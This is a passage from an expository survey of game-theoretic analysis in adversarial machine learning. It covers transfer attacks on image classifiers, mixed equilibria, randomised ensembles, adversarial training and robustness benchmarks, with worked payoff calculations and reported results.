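Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, used measured error rates as the payoffs of such a game. They ran nine transfer attacks with 181 image classifiers, 18 as substitutes and 163 as targets. The classifiers were trained for either CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and the $\ell_\infty$ budgets were 8/255 and 4/255 respectively. Some classifiers had a published defence against adversarial examples, and others had none.

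Attacks generally worked better when the substitute was of the same type as the target. On CIFAR-10, attacks with an undefended substitute raised the average error rate of the defended targets by at most 4.61 percentage points, while attacks with a defended substitute raised it by up to 17.19. Earlier benchmarks had used only undefended substitutes, so they made defended models look safer from transfer attacks than they were.

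This gives each player a choice between two options. The defender deploys a defended or an undefended model, and the attacker uses a defended or an undefended substitute. For one of the stronger attacks, VNI-FGSM, the average percentages of ImageNet pictures misclassified were:

| Attacker's substitute | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| Defended | 34.84 | 36.41 |

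The attacker wants a high error rate and the defender a low one. No cell of the table is stable, because one player can always do better by switching. If the target is defended, the attacker prefers a defended substitute (36.41% against 30.01%). The defender would then switch to an undefended model (34.84%), and the attacker would respond with an undefended substitute (58.16%). That would lead the defender back to a defended model (30.01%), and the cycle would repeat, as in the spam game. If the players kept cycling and spent equal time in each cell, the average error rate would be 39.86%.

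Both players can do better with a mixed strategy, which means choosing at random with fixed probabilities. Suppose the defender uses an undefended model with probability $q$. The attacker's expected payoff is

$$58.16q + 30.01(1-q) = 30.01 + 28.15q$$

with an undefended substitute, and

$$34.84q + 36.41(1-q) = 36.41 - 1.57q$$

with a defended one. The attacker will choose whichever is larger. As $q$ increases from zero, the larger of the two falls until they meet and rises after that, so the defender's best choice is where they are equal:

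$$29.72q = 6.40, \qquad q \approx 0.2153.$$

The defender should use an undefended model 21.53% of the time. The expected error rate is then $36.41 - 1.57 \times 0.2153 \approx 36.07\%$, whatever the attacker does.

The attacker's probability comes from the same reasoning. If the attacker uses an undefended substitute with probability $p$, the defender expects to lose $34.84 + 23.32p$ with an undefended model and $36.41 - 6.40p$ with a defended one. The two losses are equal when $29.72p = 1.57$, so $p \approx 5.28\%$, and the expected loss is again 36.07%.

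The two calculations had to agree because of John von Neumann's minimax theorem. In a zero-sum game with finitely many options, max-min equals min-max when both players can use mixed strategies. Without mixing, the max-min here is 34.84 and the min-max is 36.41, so seeing the other player's move is worth 1.57 points. With mixing, both are 36.07. More generally, as Li, Meng and colleagues (2022) note in *A Survey of Decision Making in Adversarial Games*, every game with finitely many players and options has at least one Nash equilibrium in mixed strategies. Finding one is computationally easy in two-player zero-sum games but hard in general.

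Mixed strategies aren't always necessary. For the same attack on CIFAR-10, a defended model has a lower error rate than an undefended one whichever of the two substitutes the attacker uses, so the defender should always use the defended model.

### Does transparency make a model less secure?

Fenaux and colleagues then modelled a defender who had to disclose whether the model was defended. In this Stackelberg game, the defender moves first and must pick one option with certainty. In the ImageNet example, the defender would choose a defended model and lose 36.41%, which is 0.34 points more than in the simultaneous game. Disclosure increased the defender's loss in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and dataset, by 0.02 to 1.04 points. When the attacker could choose among all nine attacks, the increase was 0.18 points on ImageNet and zero on CIFAR-10. They conclude that transparency can conflict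 with security.

The calculation supports a narrower conclusion, that the defender loses by revealing a definite choice but not by revealing the policy. If the defender announced that 21.53% of the models were undefended, the attacker would still expect 36.07% from either substitute and would gain nothing from the announcement. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a different game, in which a defender places sensors in a network and an intruder picks a route. When the players' payoffs are exactly opposed (up to a scaling factor), publishing the probabilities doesn't hurt the defender, although committing to one arrangement can. Even when payoffs aren't opposed, a defender who publishes the best probabilities does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium, if the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour.

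Security agencies already rely on this distinction. Li and colleagues mention ARMOR, a program that Los Angeles International Airport began using in 2007 to schedule road checkpoints at random. Someone who watches the roads for a month can learn how often each one has a checkpoint, but not where the police will be tomorrow.

How much the defender loses by being open also depends on which errors we count. The percentages in the table include mistakes that the models make without any attack, which are 24.22% for undefended ImageNet models and 28.34% for defended ones. If we subtract these, the attack adds 33.94 or 10.62 points to the error of an undefended model, depending on the substitute, and only 1.67 or 8.07 points to that of a defended one. The defended model is then better in both cases, so the defender has no reason to mix the two and loses nothing by being open. The same subtraction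 removes the measured loss for five of the six attacks that showed one on ImageNet, and for two of the five on CIFAR-10. The original game isn't wrong, because a defender has good reason to care about total errors. But on ImageNet, most of the apparent benefit of secrecy comes from defended models being less accurate on ordinary pictures.

### Unknown payoffs, careless attackers and repeated play

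All of these games assume that the defender knows what the attacker wants. *Gradient Methods for Solving Stackelberg Games* (Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2019) calls this the common knowledge hypothesis. A filter's owner rarely knows how much a spammer earns from a delivered message or loses by adding a word. The attacker may know just as little about the filter. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek) calls perfect knowledge of the classifier an unrealistic assumption and studies how a spammer could learn enough about a filter to defeat it.

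Bayesian games replace the missing knowledge with probabilities. In Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, the defender faces an attacker with probability $p$ and an ordinary user otherwise. An attack $v$ earns the attacker a reward $R(v)$, minus a fixed penalty if the classifier detects it. The defender also loses something for each false alarm. If the defender always flagged behaviour above the same threshold, the attacker would stay just below it, so the defender has to randomise among several thresholds. The attacker does best by imitating only those ordinary users whose behaviour would also make a profitable attack. The defender still has to know $p$, the rewards and how ordinary users behave. A later paper, *Adversarial classification* (2018), applies adversarial risk analysis, in which the defender also treats the attacker's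 payoffs as uncertain.

The ImageNet game shows how much this kind of uncertainty can matter. An equilibrium strategy protects the defender from a perfectly rational attacker but doesn't take advantage of a careless one. Suppose that a share $r$ of attackers always use undefended substitutes, as the older benchmarks did, and the rest respond optimally. Starting from a policy of always using a defended model, each small increase in $q$ adds $28.15q$ to the loss from careless attackers and takes $1.57q$ off the loss from the others. Mixing is therefore worthwhile only if

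$$28.15r < 1.57(1-r), \qquad \text{or} \qquad r < 5.28\%.$$

If more than about one in nineteen attackers is careless, the defender should always use a defended model and can announce that choice without doing worse.

The single-round assumption is also strong. Dritsoula and colleagues criticise the spam game for letting each player adapt only once, and when Dalvi and colleagues allowed more rounds, the result was a cycle. They simplified the analysis by having the spammer treat each new filter as naive Bayes. Brückner and colleagues suggest that repeatedly retraining a filter on the latest spam is best seen as a repeated simultaneous game. Li and colleagues describe Markov games, in which each round's moves change the situation players face in the next.

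Repetition makes it harder to keep a random choice hidden. Suppose the defender follows the equilibrium on ImageNet by drawing one model at random and then leaving it online for a year. An attacker can send some pictures made with an undefended substitute and count how many the target gets wrong. About 58% would point to an undefended model and about 30% to a defended one. Once the attacker knows which it is, the defender's expected loss over the two possible draws is

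$$0.2153 \times 58.16 + 0.7847 \times 36.41 \approx 41.09\%,$$

which is worse than the 36.41% from openly using a defended model all along. To keep the benefit of mixing, the defender would have to draw again often enough that what the attacker learns about one draw is no help against the next.

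## Randomised defences and mixed equilibria

A defender can choose a classifier at random for each query. Suppose one classifier fails only if the attacker makes change $a$, another fails only if the attacker makes change $b$, and the attacker can make only one change. If the defender always uses the same classifier, an attacker who knows which one it is will always succeed. If the defender instead tosses a fair coin for each query, either change works only half the time.

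Game theorists call this matching pennies. The harder question is whether real classifiers fail in such conveniently different ways.

### Equilibria in the adversarial examples game

*Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) studies a zero-sum game between a two-class classifier and an attacker who decides where to move every possible input within an $\ell_2$ budget. This game can have a pure equilibrium, in which neither player randomises, but it may be trivial. For example, if the classes form two overlapping bell curves, the attacker pushes every point towards the boundary between them, and the defender gains nothing by moving the boundary.

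The trivial equilibrium disappears once moving points costs the attacker something. The attacker then maximises

$$R(h,\phi) - \lambda\,\Omega(\phi), \qquad 0 < \lambda < 1,$$

where $R$ is the error rate of classifier $h$ under attack $\phi$, and $\Omega$ is either the share of points that the attacker moves or the average distance. It now pays to move only those points that can reach the boundary. Once they have moved, the strip next to the boundary contains only points of the other class, so the defender should change the label there, and the attacker then needs a new attack. Pinot and colleagues proved that this game has no pure equilibrium, assuming that every input can occur with either label.

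They also proved that a mix can beat any single classifier $h_1$. The defender finds the best attack on $h_1$, then finds the classifier $h_2$ that does best against that attack. The defender then uses $h_1$ most of the time and $h_2$ otherwise. This mix scores strictly better than $h_1$ alone if the probability of using $h_1$ is above both $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$. Because the score subtracts the attacker's penalties, the theorem doesn't by itself guarantee a lower error rate.

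The practical version, Boosted Adversarial Training (BAT), trains one network on attacked images and another on adversarial examples that fool the first. Pinot and colleagues tested it with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes repeated steps along the input gradient and moves back within the perturbation budget whenever a step exceeds it. On CIFAR-10, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, a mix that used the second network 20% of the time classified 55% of attacked images correctly, compared with 42% for ordinary adversarial training.

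Whether an equilibrium exists when both players randomise was still open. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, answered this for an attacker who pays no penalty. Let $\mu$ be a probability distribution over classifiers $\theta$, and let $Q$ be any distribution of data that the attacker can produce within the budget. Then

$$\inf_\mu \max_Q \; \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu,\,(x,y)\sim Q}\,[\ell(\theta,(x,y))] \;=\; \max_Q \inf_\mu \; \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu,\,(x,y)\sim Q}\,[\ell(\theta,(x,y))].$$

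The loss $\ell$ must be non-negative, bounded and upper semicontinuous in the input. Error counts satisfy the last condition for two-class neural networks with continuous activation functions. Under these conditions, for any $\delta > 0$ there is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain more than $\delta$ by changing strategy alone. An exact equilibrium exists if some mix of classifiers attains the lowest possible risk, as it does when the defender has finitely many classifiers. *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (2023) extends the result to a slightly different version of the game.

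Meunier and colleagues illustrate the game on a number line. Half of the data have the label $-1$ and sit at 0. The rest have the label $+1$ and are split evenly between $-1$ and $1$. The attacker can move each point by up to 1. Classifier $f_1$ predicts $+1$ to the left of $-\tfrac12$, and $f_2$ predicts $+1$ to the right of $\tfrac12$. Each is wrong on a quarter of the data without an attack and on all of it under attack. Choosing between them with equal probability reduces the error under attack to three quarters, because the attacker can move every $+1$ point to 0, where both classifiers fail, but can fool only one classifier by moving a point at 0 left or right. If the attacker always moved the points at 0 to the right, the defender would do better to use $f_1$ every time, so at equilibrium the attacker also randomises, moving them left or right with equal probability.

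The advantage was much smaller on real images. On CIFAR-10, mixes of standard image networks beat a single adversarially trained one by a little over 1%, but training took about four times as long for two networks and twelve times as long for four.

### When a fixed classifier does as well

Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, worked out exactly how much a mix gains. For each input, take the probability that the defender draws a classifier that the attacker could have fooled with a change made specially for it. Subtract the highest probability of success that any single change achieves. The result is the matching penny gap $\pi$, and the error rate of the mix under attack is

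$$R(\text{mix}) = \mathbb{E}_{h\sim\mu}[R(h)] - \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}[\pi(x,y)].$$

In the example with changes $a$ and $b$, the average risk of the two classifiers is 1 and the gap is ½. A mix beats its best member only if the average gap is larger than the difference between the average member's risk and the best member's. Adding a weak classifier increases that difference, even if it fails in different places from the others.

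The gap can take extreme values. Mixing classifiers with parallel boundaries gains nothing, because they fail together. At the other extreme is a single input with infinitely many linear classifiers, each with a boundary that touches the edge of the attacker's budget at a different point. The attacker can fool any one of them, but no single change to the input fools more than one, so a mix spread evenly over all of them has zero risk.

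The benefit of randomising also depends on the attacker's strength. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) compares even mixes of two classifiers with the best fixed one on three datasets, in a setting where people alter their own features to get a better decision. The mix had no advantage when altering features was prohibitively hard or so easy that everyone could do it. Between these extremes, it usually did better.

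A mix may beat all its members and still lose to a fixed classifier built from them. Suppose there are two classes, and let $h(x)$ be the probability that the mix answers $+1$. For any threshold $t$, let $h^t$ be the fixed classifier that answers $+1$ when $h(x) > t$. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues proved that

$$R(h) \;\ge\; \int_0^1 R(h^t)\,dt,$$

so at least one threshold gives a fixed classifier that is as robust as the mix or better.

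On the number line, the even mix answers $+1$ with probability ½ on the outside and probability 0 in the middle. With a threshold below ½, the fixed classifier answers $+1$ on both sides, and the attacker can make it wrong on every input, so its risk is 1. With a threshold of ½ or more, it always answers $-1$ and is wrong half the time, so its risk is ½. The mix's risk is the average of the two, ¾. The higher threshold therefore gives a lower risk than the mix, but the resulting classifier is useless because its answer never depends on the input.

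This doesn't contradict Pinot and colleagues, whose attacker is penalised for moving points. The result fails with more than two classes, so it doesn't cover most image benchmarks. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues cite a small example in which the best classifier is random and no fixed one matches it. In *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (2025), Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues studied the multiclass case and concluded that randomisation can play a "crucial role" there.

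Mixing also has the advantage of needing less computation per query. The fixed classifier built from a finite mix takes a weighted vote, so it must run every member on every query, while the mix runs only one.

### Randomised ensembles under a better attack

BAT's advantage came from a weak test. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) examined the version of PGD that Pinot and colleagues had used, which follows the gradient of the average loss over the mix. For linear classifiers, this direction is a weighted sum of the members' weights, so the attack targets an averaged classifier that may not be in the mix at all. Against the two classifiers that fail on $a$ and $b$, it could make half of each change and fool neither classifier.

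Their own attack, ARC, goes through the members one at a time, starting with the most probable. It looks for an adjustment that would fool that member and keeps it unless the mix's expected accuracy rises. They trained BAT mixes on several datasets and measured robust accuracy in per cent:

| Dataset and network | $\ell_\infty$ budget | One adversarially trained network | BAT mix under PGD | BAT mix under ARC |
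|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 8/255 | 45.66 | 61.10 | 40.71 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 8/255 | 51.73 | 61.61 | 47.43 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 4/255 | 24.33 | 35.92 | 19.54 |

Every BAT mix tested did worse than the single network under ARC. Running PGD from ten random starting points didn't reveal the problem, and it gave an even higher estimate of 62.95% for the first mix in the table.

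Simple arithmetic would have revealed it. That mix used its first network about 90% of the time, and ordinary PGD could make that network misclassify 54.34% of images. An attacker who ignored the second network would therefore have caused errors at least $0.9 \times 54.34 \approx 48.9\%$ of the time, leaving an accuracy of at most 51.1%.

A different ensemble did even worse. Its three networks were trained with DVERGE, a method that gives networks different weaknesses, and each withstood about 87% of the attacks built for the others. An attacker who fooled one network at a time would have left an even mix of the three about 58% accurate. PGD on the average loss reduced accuracy to 43.36%, and ARC reduced it to 14.88%. Evidently, many changes fooled several networks at once, though attacks on a single network seldom found them.

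Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, later showed why BAT's uneven mix was a bad idea in the first place. Suppose the defender uses the first of two classifiers with probability $\alpha$. The risk is

$$\eta(\alpha) = s + p_1\alpha + p_2(1-\alpha) + m\max(\alpha, 1-\alpha),$$

where $s$ is the share of images on which one change fools both classifiers, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares on which the attacker can fool only the first or only the second, and $m$ is the share on which the attacker can fool either but needs a different change for each. As a graph, this is two straight lines that meet at $\alpha = \tfrac12$. The lowest point is therefore at 0, ½ or 1, and no other mix can be the only best choice. The even mix wins exactly when $m$ is larger than the difference between the two classifiers' own risks. (The uneven mix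 in the game of Fenaux and colleagues arose because their attacker chose between two substitutes for the whole dataset, not a separate change for each picture.)

BAT's second network has no robustness, so its risk is 100%. With a first network whose risk is 54.34%, $m$ would have to exceed 45.66%. That means that on more than 84% of the images where the attacker can fool the first network, no change that fools it would also fool the second. This condition is hard to meet because attacks transfer between networks.

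Dbouk and Shanbhag still think randomised ensembles are worth building. Their training method, BARRE, aims to give the ensemble's members similar risks. They report that it matches the robustness of adversarial training and of a leading fixed ensemble with a fraction of the computation per query. This result supports randomising to save computation more than it supports randomising to gain robustness.

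### What the attacker must not see

The attacker in these games may know every classifier in the mix and the probability of each, but not which one is drawn. If the attacker sees the draw before choosing a change, the risk rises to the members' average, $\mathbb{E}[R(h)]$, which is never lower than the best member's risk. The matching penny gap is therefore exactly how much hiding the draw reduces the risk, and a predictable random-number generator would undo that reduction.

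A defender could also make one random draw and keep it secret. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks* considers a company whose detector is public but which deploys a retrained copy, whose parameters differ because training is random. In this 2025 study, changing 10 bytes of a malicious file evaded the detector 90% of the time when the attacker had white-box access, but only 35% of the time when the attacker had worked on a single substitute model. Attackers who trained more substitutes and looked for changes that fooled all of them came close to the white-box rate, so secrecy helped little against them.

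Bose, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Example Games*, studied an attacker who knows only the family $\mathcal{F}$ to which the model belongs and can't query it. They train a generator $g$, a network that turns images into adversarial examples using random numbers $z$, against a classifier that keeps adapting:

$$\max_{g} \min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,z}\,[\ell(f(g(x,y,z)),y)].$$

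They proved that if the loss, the distance and the family are convex, and the generator can be any measurable function within the budget, then the order of max and min doesn't matter, so an equilibrium exists. Linear classifiers on fixed features form a convex family. Neural networks with a fixed architecture don't, so the theorem is only a guide for them and doesn't guarantee an equilibrium.

On CIFAR-10, with a budget of about 8/255, the attack still succeeded 87.0% of the time against networks with the same design as the attacker's but different training data, compared with 84.0% for the best of four rival methods. Against a public adversarially trained model, it raised the error rate only from 12.9% to 21.6%. This probably overstates the defence's robustness, because the attacker trained against undefended networks, which Fenaux and colleagues later found to be poor substitutes for defended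 ones.

### What repeated queries do

An attacker who needs only one success can keep trying. If a randomised classifier labels an adversarial example correctly with probability $p$, it labels the example correctly in all $N$ independent attempts with probability $p^N$. The coin-tossing defender from the start of this section withstands ten attempts about 0.1% of the time. Even with $p = 0.99$, the chance of withstanding 100 attempts is 37%.

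Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) describe how attackers can benefit from resubmitting the same image to a randomised defence in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*. They call this the Nag Factor, after children who ask until their parents give in. They tested it on randomised smoothing, a defence that takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of an image. When they fixed the noise in advance, resubmitting an image never changed the answer. When they used fresh noise each time, robust accuracy fell with more attempts, even with 100 copies per vote.

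Their attacker always resubmits the same input, which favours the fixed classifier. If the defender with two classifiers had secretly picked one and kept it, an attacker who tried $a$ and then $b$ would be certain to succeed by the second attempt. Tossing a coin before each attempt would instead give the defender a 25% chance of surviving both. Expected error is the right measure for some attackers, such as a spammer who sends a million messages and cares how many arrive, but someone smuggling in malware may need only one file to get through.

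Lucas and colleagues also tested whether randomness helps against a white-box attacker in a single attempt. For smoothing, the fixed and random versions were about equally robust once five copies voted. The results were less clear for DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then removes it with an image-generating model. Its robust accuracy was 88% with fresh noise, 67% with one fixed noise pattern and 83% with two alternating patterns. They stress that most of the robustness survives without randomness, but a loss of 21 points is substantial. Some of that loss may arise because a standard attack works poorly against changing noise, rather than from a real difference in robustness.

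Engineers who protect power grids from false sensor readings use a related idea, moving target defence, which changes the system before an attacker can use what earlier probing revealed. *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (2025) replaces a single detector with a pool of neural networks and combines their decisions. The variety comes from altering the models rather than drawing one for each query. *Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion* (2026) compares defenders who always make the highest-value change with defenders who choose at random among varied changes. Detection rates under random choice still declined as the attacker collected more measurements, but they stayed substantially higher.

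## Adversarial training and testing by attack

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model throughout training and teaches it the correct labels for the attacked images. It is the most widely studied empirical defence, meaning one whose strength researchers judge by the attacks it has withstood. The results therefore depend on how good the attacks are, both in training and in testing.

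### How adversarial training works

The standard version comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. It looks for the weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)\Big].$$

The inner maximisation is the best response of a white-box attacker who moves second, and the outer minimisation is the defender's choice of weights. For each batch of training images, the procedure is:

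1. Add a random perturbation $\delta$ within the budget to each image.
2. Compute the input gradient and move every pixel value by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. If a value leaves the allowed range, move it back to the edge. In symbols, $\delta \leftarrow \Pi_\epsilon\big(\delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta L(f_\theta(x+\delta),y))\big)$, where $\Pi_\epsilon$ is the moving back.
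3. Repeat step 2 a fixed number of times.
4. Adjust the weights to lower the average loss on the attacked images, then take the next batch.

Steps 1 to 3 are the PGD attack. (The attack climbs the loss, but the "descent" in its name refers to the negative loss.) For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255. If the random start moves a colour value from 120 to 125 and the gradient keeps pointing up, the value rises to 127, then to 128, the limit set by the budget, and stays there.

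Step 4 treats the attacked images as fixed, although changing the weights would require a new attack. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the loss function is smooth and the attack finds an exact maximum of the inner problem. The gradient with respect to the weights at that maximum then shows how to reduce the worst-case loss. Neither condition strictly holds, because common networks are not smooth everywhere and PGD finds only approximate maxima. The loss on attacked images still fell steadily in the experiments.

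The inner search leaves a more serious gap. If it always found the true maximum, a loss close to zero would guarantee that no allowed perturbation fools the model. But PGD can stop at a local maximum, so the loss it finds is only a lower bound on the worst case, and training reduces that bound. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The end points lay far apart, but their losses were nearly the same, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack based on gradients alone would do much better, but conceded that isolated, much higher maxima might exist.

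Their CIFAR-10 network labelled 87.3% of ordinary test images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under a single-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20. Transfer attacks lowered accuracy less. The network labelled 86.0% of images correctly when PGD had generated them on an undefended copy, and 64.2% when PGD had generated them on a second adversarially trained copy. Fenaux and colleagues later found the same pattern.

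Searching for an attack with ten steps per image makes a round of training take about nine times as much computation as usual. Training against a one-step attack takes much less, but at large budgets the network may learn to resist only the narrow set of perturbations that one step produces, and then PGD defeats it completely. This failure, called catastrophic overfitting, is still a problem. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a fast method that collapsed in half of its runs without a safeguard and in none of four runs with one. With the safeguard, its robust accuracy came within 0.1 points of a multi-step method's.

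Adversarial training can also fail if the network is too small. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD attacks, some ended up giving every image the same label, although those networks learned well when trained on ordinary images.

### TRADES

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, proposed the main variant. They start by splitting the errors under attack into two groups:

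$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}.$$

The natural error $R_{\text{nat}}$ is the share of images that the classifier gets wrong with no attack. The boundary error $R_{\text{bdy}}$ is the share that it gets right but that lie close enough to the decision boundary for an attacker to push them over. Their method, TRADES, has a term for each:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\, L(f_\theta(x), y) \;+\; \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(f_\theta(x), f_\theta(x+\delta)) \Big].$$

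The term on the left is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. The term on the right penalises any difference between the model's outputs on the unaltered and attacked images, which pushes the boundary away from the data. This second term doesn't use the correct label, so developers can also apply it to unlabelled images. At $\delta = 0$ the two outputs are identical and the gradient is zero, so the search has to start from a little random noise.

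The number $1/\lambda$ sets how much robustness counts. Zhang and colleagues varied it for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.031 (about 7.9/255) and 20 steps of PGD as the test:

| $1/\lambda$ | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 |
| 0.4 | 87.91 | 41.50 |
| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 |
| 2 | 85.22 | 48.22 |
| 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 |

The trade-off gets worse at higher values. Going from 0.1 to 1 raises robust accuracy by 18 points and lowers ordinary accuracy by 4, while going from 1 to 5 raises robust accuracy by 6 and lowers ordinary accuracy by 5. On handwritten digits, ordinary accuracy fell by only a quarter of a point over the whole range.

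An artificial example shows how extreme the conflict can be. A line is divided into stripes of width $\epsilon$ with alternating labels. A classifier that has learned the stripes makes no natural errors, but an attack can move any point into a stripe with the other label, so its error under attack is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, with or without an attack. TRADES approaches the first classifier when $1/\lambda$ is tiny and the second when it is huge. Real photographs aren't arranged in such stripes, so the example proves that a conflict is possible but gives little indication of its size in practice.

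### Two criticisms from game theory

Steps 1 to 4 look like a game in which attacker and defender take turns responding to each other. The spam game of Dalvi and colleagues showed that such turns can repeat in a cycle. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022) proved in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that adversarial training can also cycle, even with a linear classifier.

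In their model, the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and feature $i$ has the average value $y\mu_i$. A feature is non-robust if $|\mu_i| \le \epsilon$, because the attacker can then move its average to the other side of zero. For example, a feature might average 0.2 in the positive class and $-0.2$ in the negative class, with an attack budget $\epsilon$ of 0.5. If the classifier gives the feature a positive weight, the attacker lowers its average to $-0.3$ in the positive class and raises it to 0.3 in the negative class. A classifier trained on this data gives the feature a negative weight. The attacker then pushes the other way, the positive-class average becomes 0.7, and the weight turns positive again. With enough such features and strong enough regularisation (a penalty on large weights), the weights never converge, and the classifier relies on non-robust features in every round.

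The game does have a Nash equilibrium. The attacker moves each non-robust feature just far enough to make its average the same in both classes, and the defender gives it no weight. Balcan and colleagues proved that every equilibrium has the same classifier and that it ignores all non-robust features. A defender can reach it by skipping the turns. For a linear classifier, the worst-case loss has a formula,

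$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\; 1 - y\,w\cdot x + \epsilon\|w\|_1)\big] + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|_2^2,$$

where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights and $\lambda$ here sets the strength of the regularisation. Minimising this directly gives the robust classifier.

The theorem applies most clearly to large updates, because it assumes that the defender retrains fully against each attack before the attacker responds. In ordinary adversarial training, practitioners change the weights only slightly between attacks. In the linear model, these small steps follow a slope of the formula above, which is convex, so they should converge if they shrink over time. But Balcan and colleagues report experiments in which standard adversarial training failed to converge, so the problem isn't purely theoretical.

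Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, object to the loss function instead. Both players care about the error rate, but an error count jumps from 0 to 1 and so provides no useful gradient. Developers therefore substitute a smooth loss, usually cross-entropy, $-\ln p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that includes the paper, explains that theory and practice differ because of this substitution.

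Cross-entropy works well for the defender as a substitute for the error count. Suitably scaled, it is never smaller than that count, so pushing it down also pushes the errors down. This reasoning fails for the attacker, because raising an upper bound doesn't have to raise the quantity it bounds. Suppose there are ten classes and two possible perturbations. The first gives the correct label a probability of 0.11 and each of the others about 0.099. The second gives the correct label 0.45 and a single wrong label 0.55. Cross-entropy is 2.21 for the first and 0.80 for the second, so an attacker who maximises it picks the first, even though the model still labels that image correctly and the second would have caused an error.

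Robey and colleagues therefore give the players different objectives. For each wrong class, the attacker looks for a perturbation that maximises that class's score minus the correct class's score. This difference is positive exactly when the attack succeeds. The defender minimises cross-entropy at the perturbation the attacker found. The two objectives are no longer opposites, so the game is not zero-sum, although the underlying contest over classification errors still is.

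The flaw seems to matter more for the theory than for the results. The new training method prevented robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images declines late in training. But developers can also avoid that decline by keeping the best version of the network from earlier in training, and ordinary adversarial training then performs about as well. Mądry and colleagues had also tried an attack based on score differences, which left their network 46.8% accurate, a point more than PGD with cross-entropy did.

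### Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tracks robust accuracy under a common test called AutoAttack and also records the lowest figure that any attack has produced. Its list for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 included these models in April 2026:

| Model | Ordinary accuracy (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Best known robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 94.78 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
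| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14 | 44.04 | 44.04 |
| TRADES | 84.92 | 53.08 | 53.08 |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, smaller model | 93.11 | 71.59 | 71.59 |
| MeanSparse | 93.60 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, largest model | 93.68 | 73.71 | 73.71 |

The last three were the top three entries. MeanSparse is added to a trained network to suppress small variations in its internal features. The top model was from 2024, and each of the top five used at least 50 million synthetic images.

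That model came out of an attempt to learn how far scale could go. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. They then fitted the loss to

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

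where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training images, and $B$ and $E$ depend on how realistic the images are. $E$ is the part of the loss that no amount of scale removes.

According to the fit, the previous record holder was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. A model with 79 million parameters, trained on more images with the same amount of computation, beat the 267-million-parameter record holder by about a point. The largest model gained another two points. But the fit predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. Reaching that level with 2024 methods would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time.

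To find out why there should be a ceiling, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 attacked test images that their best model got wrong. Three team members and GPT-4 tried to label them and judged 727 to be invalid, meaning that the picture no longer recognisably showed its original class. In 39% of those, the model and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. If people labelled correctly all the attacked images that the model got right, their average accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. Without the invalid images, the model's robust accuracy rises to 79.49%.

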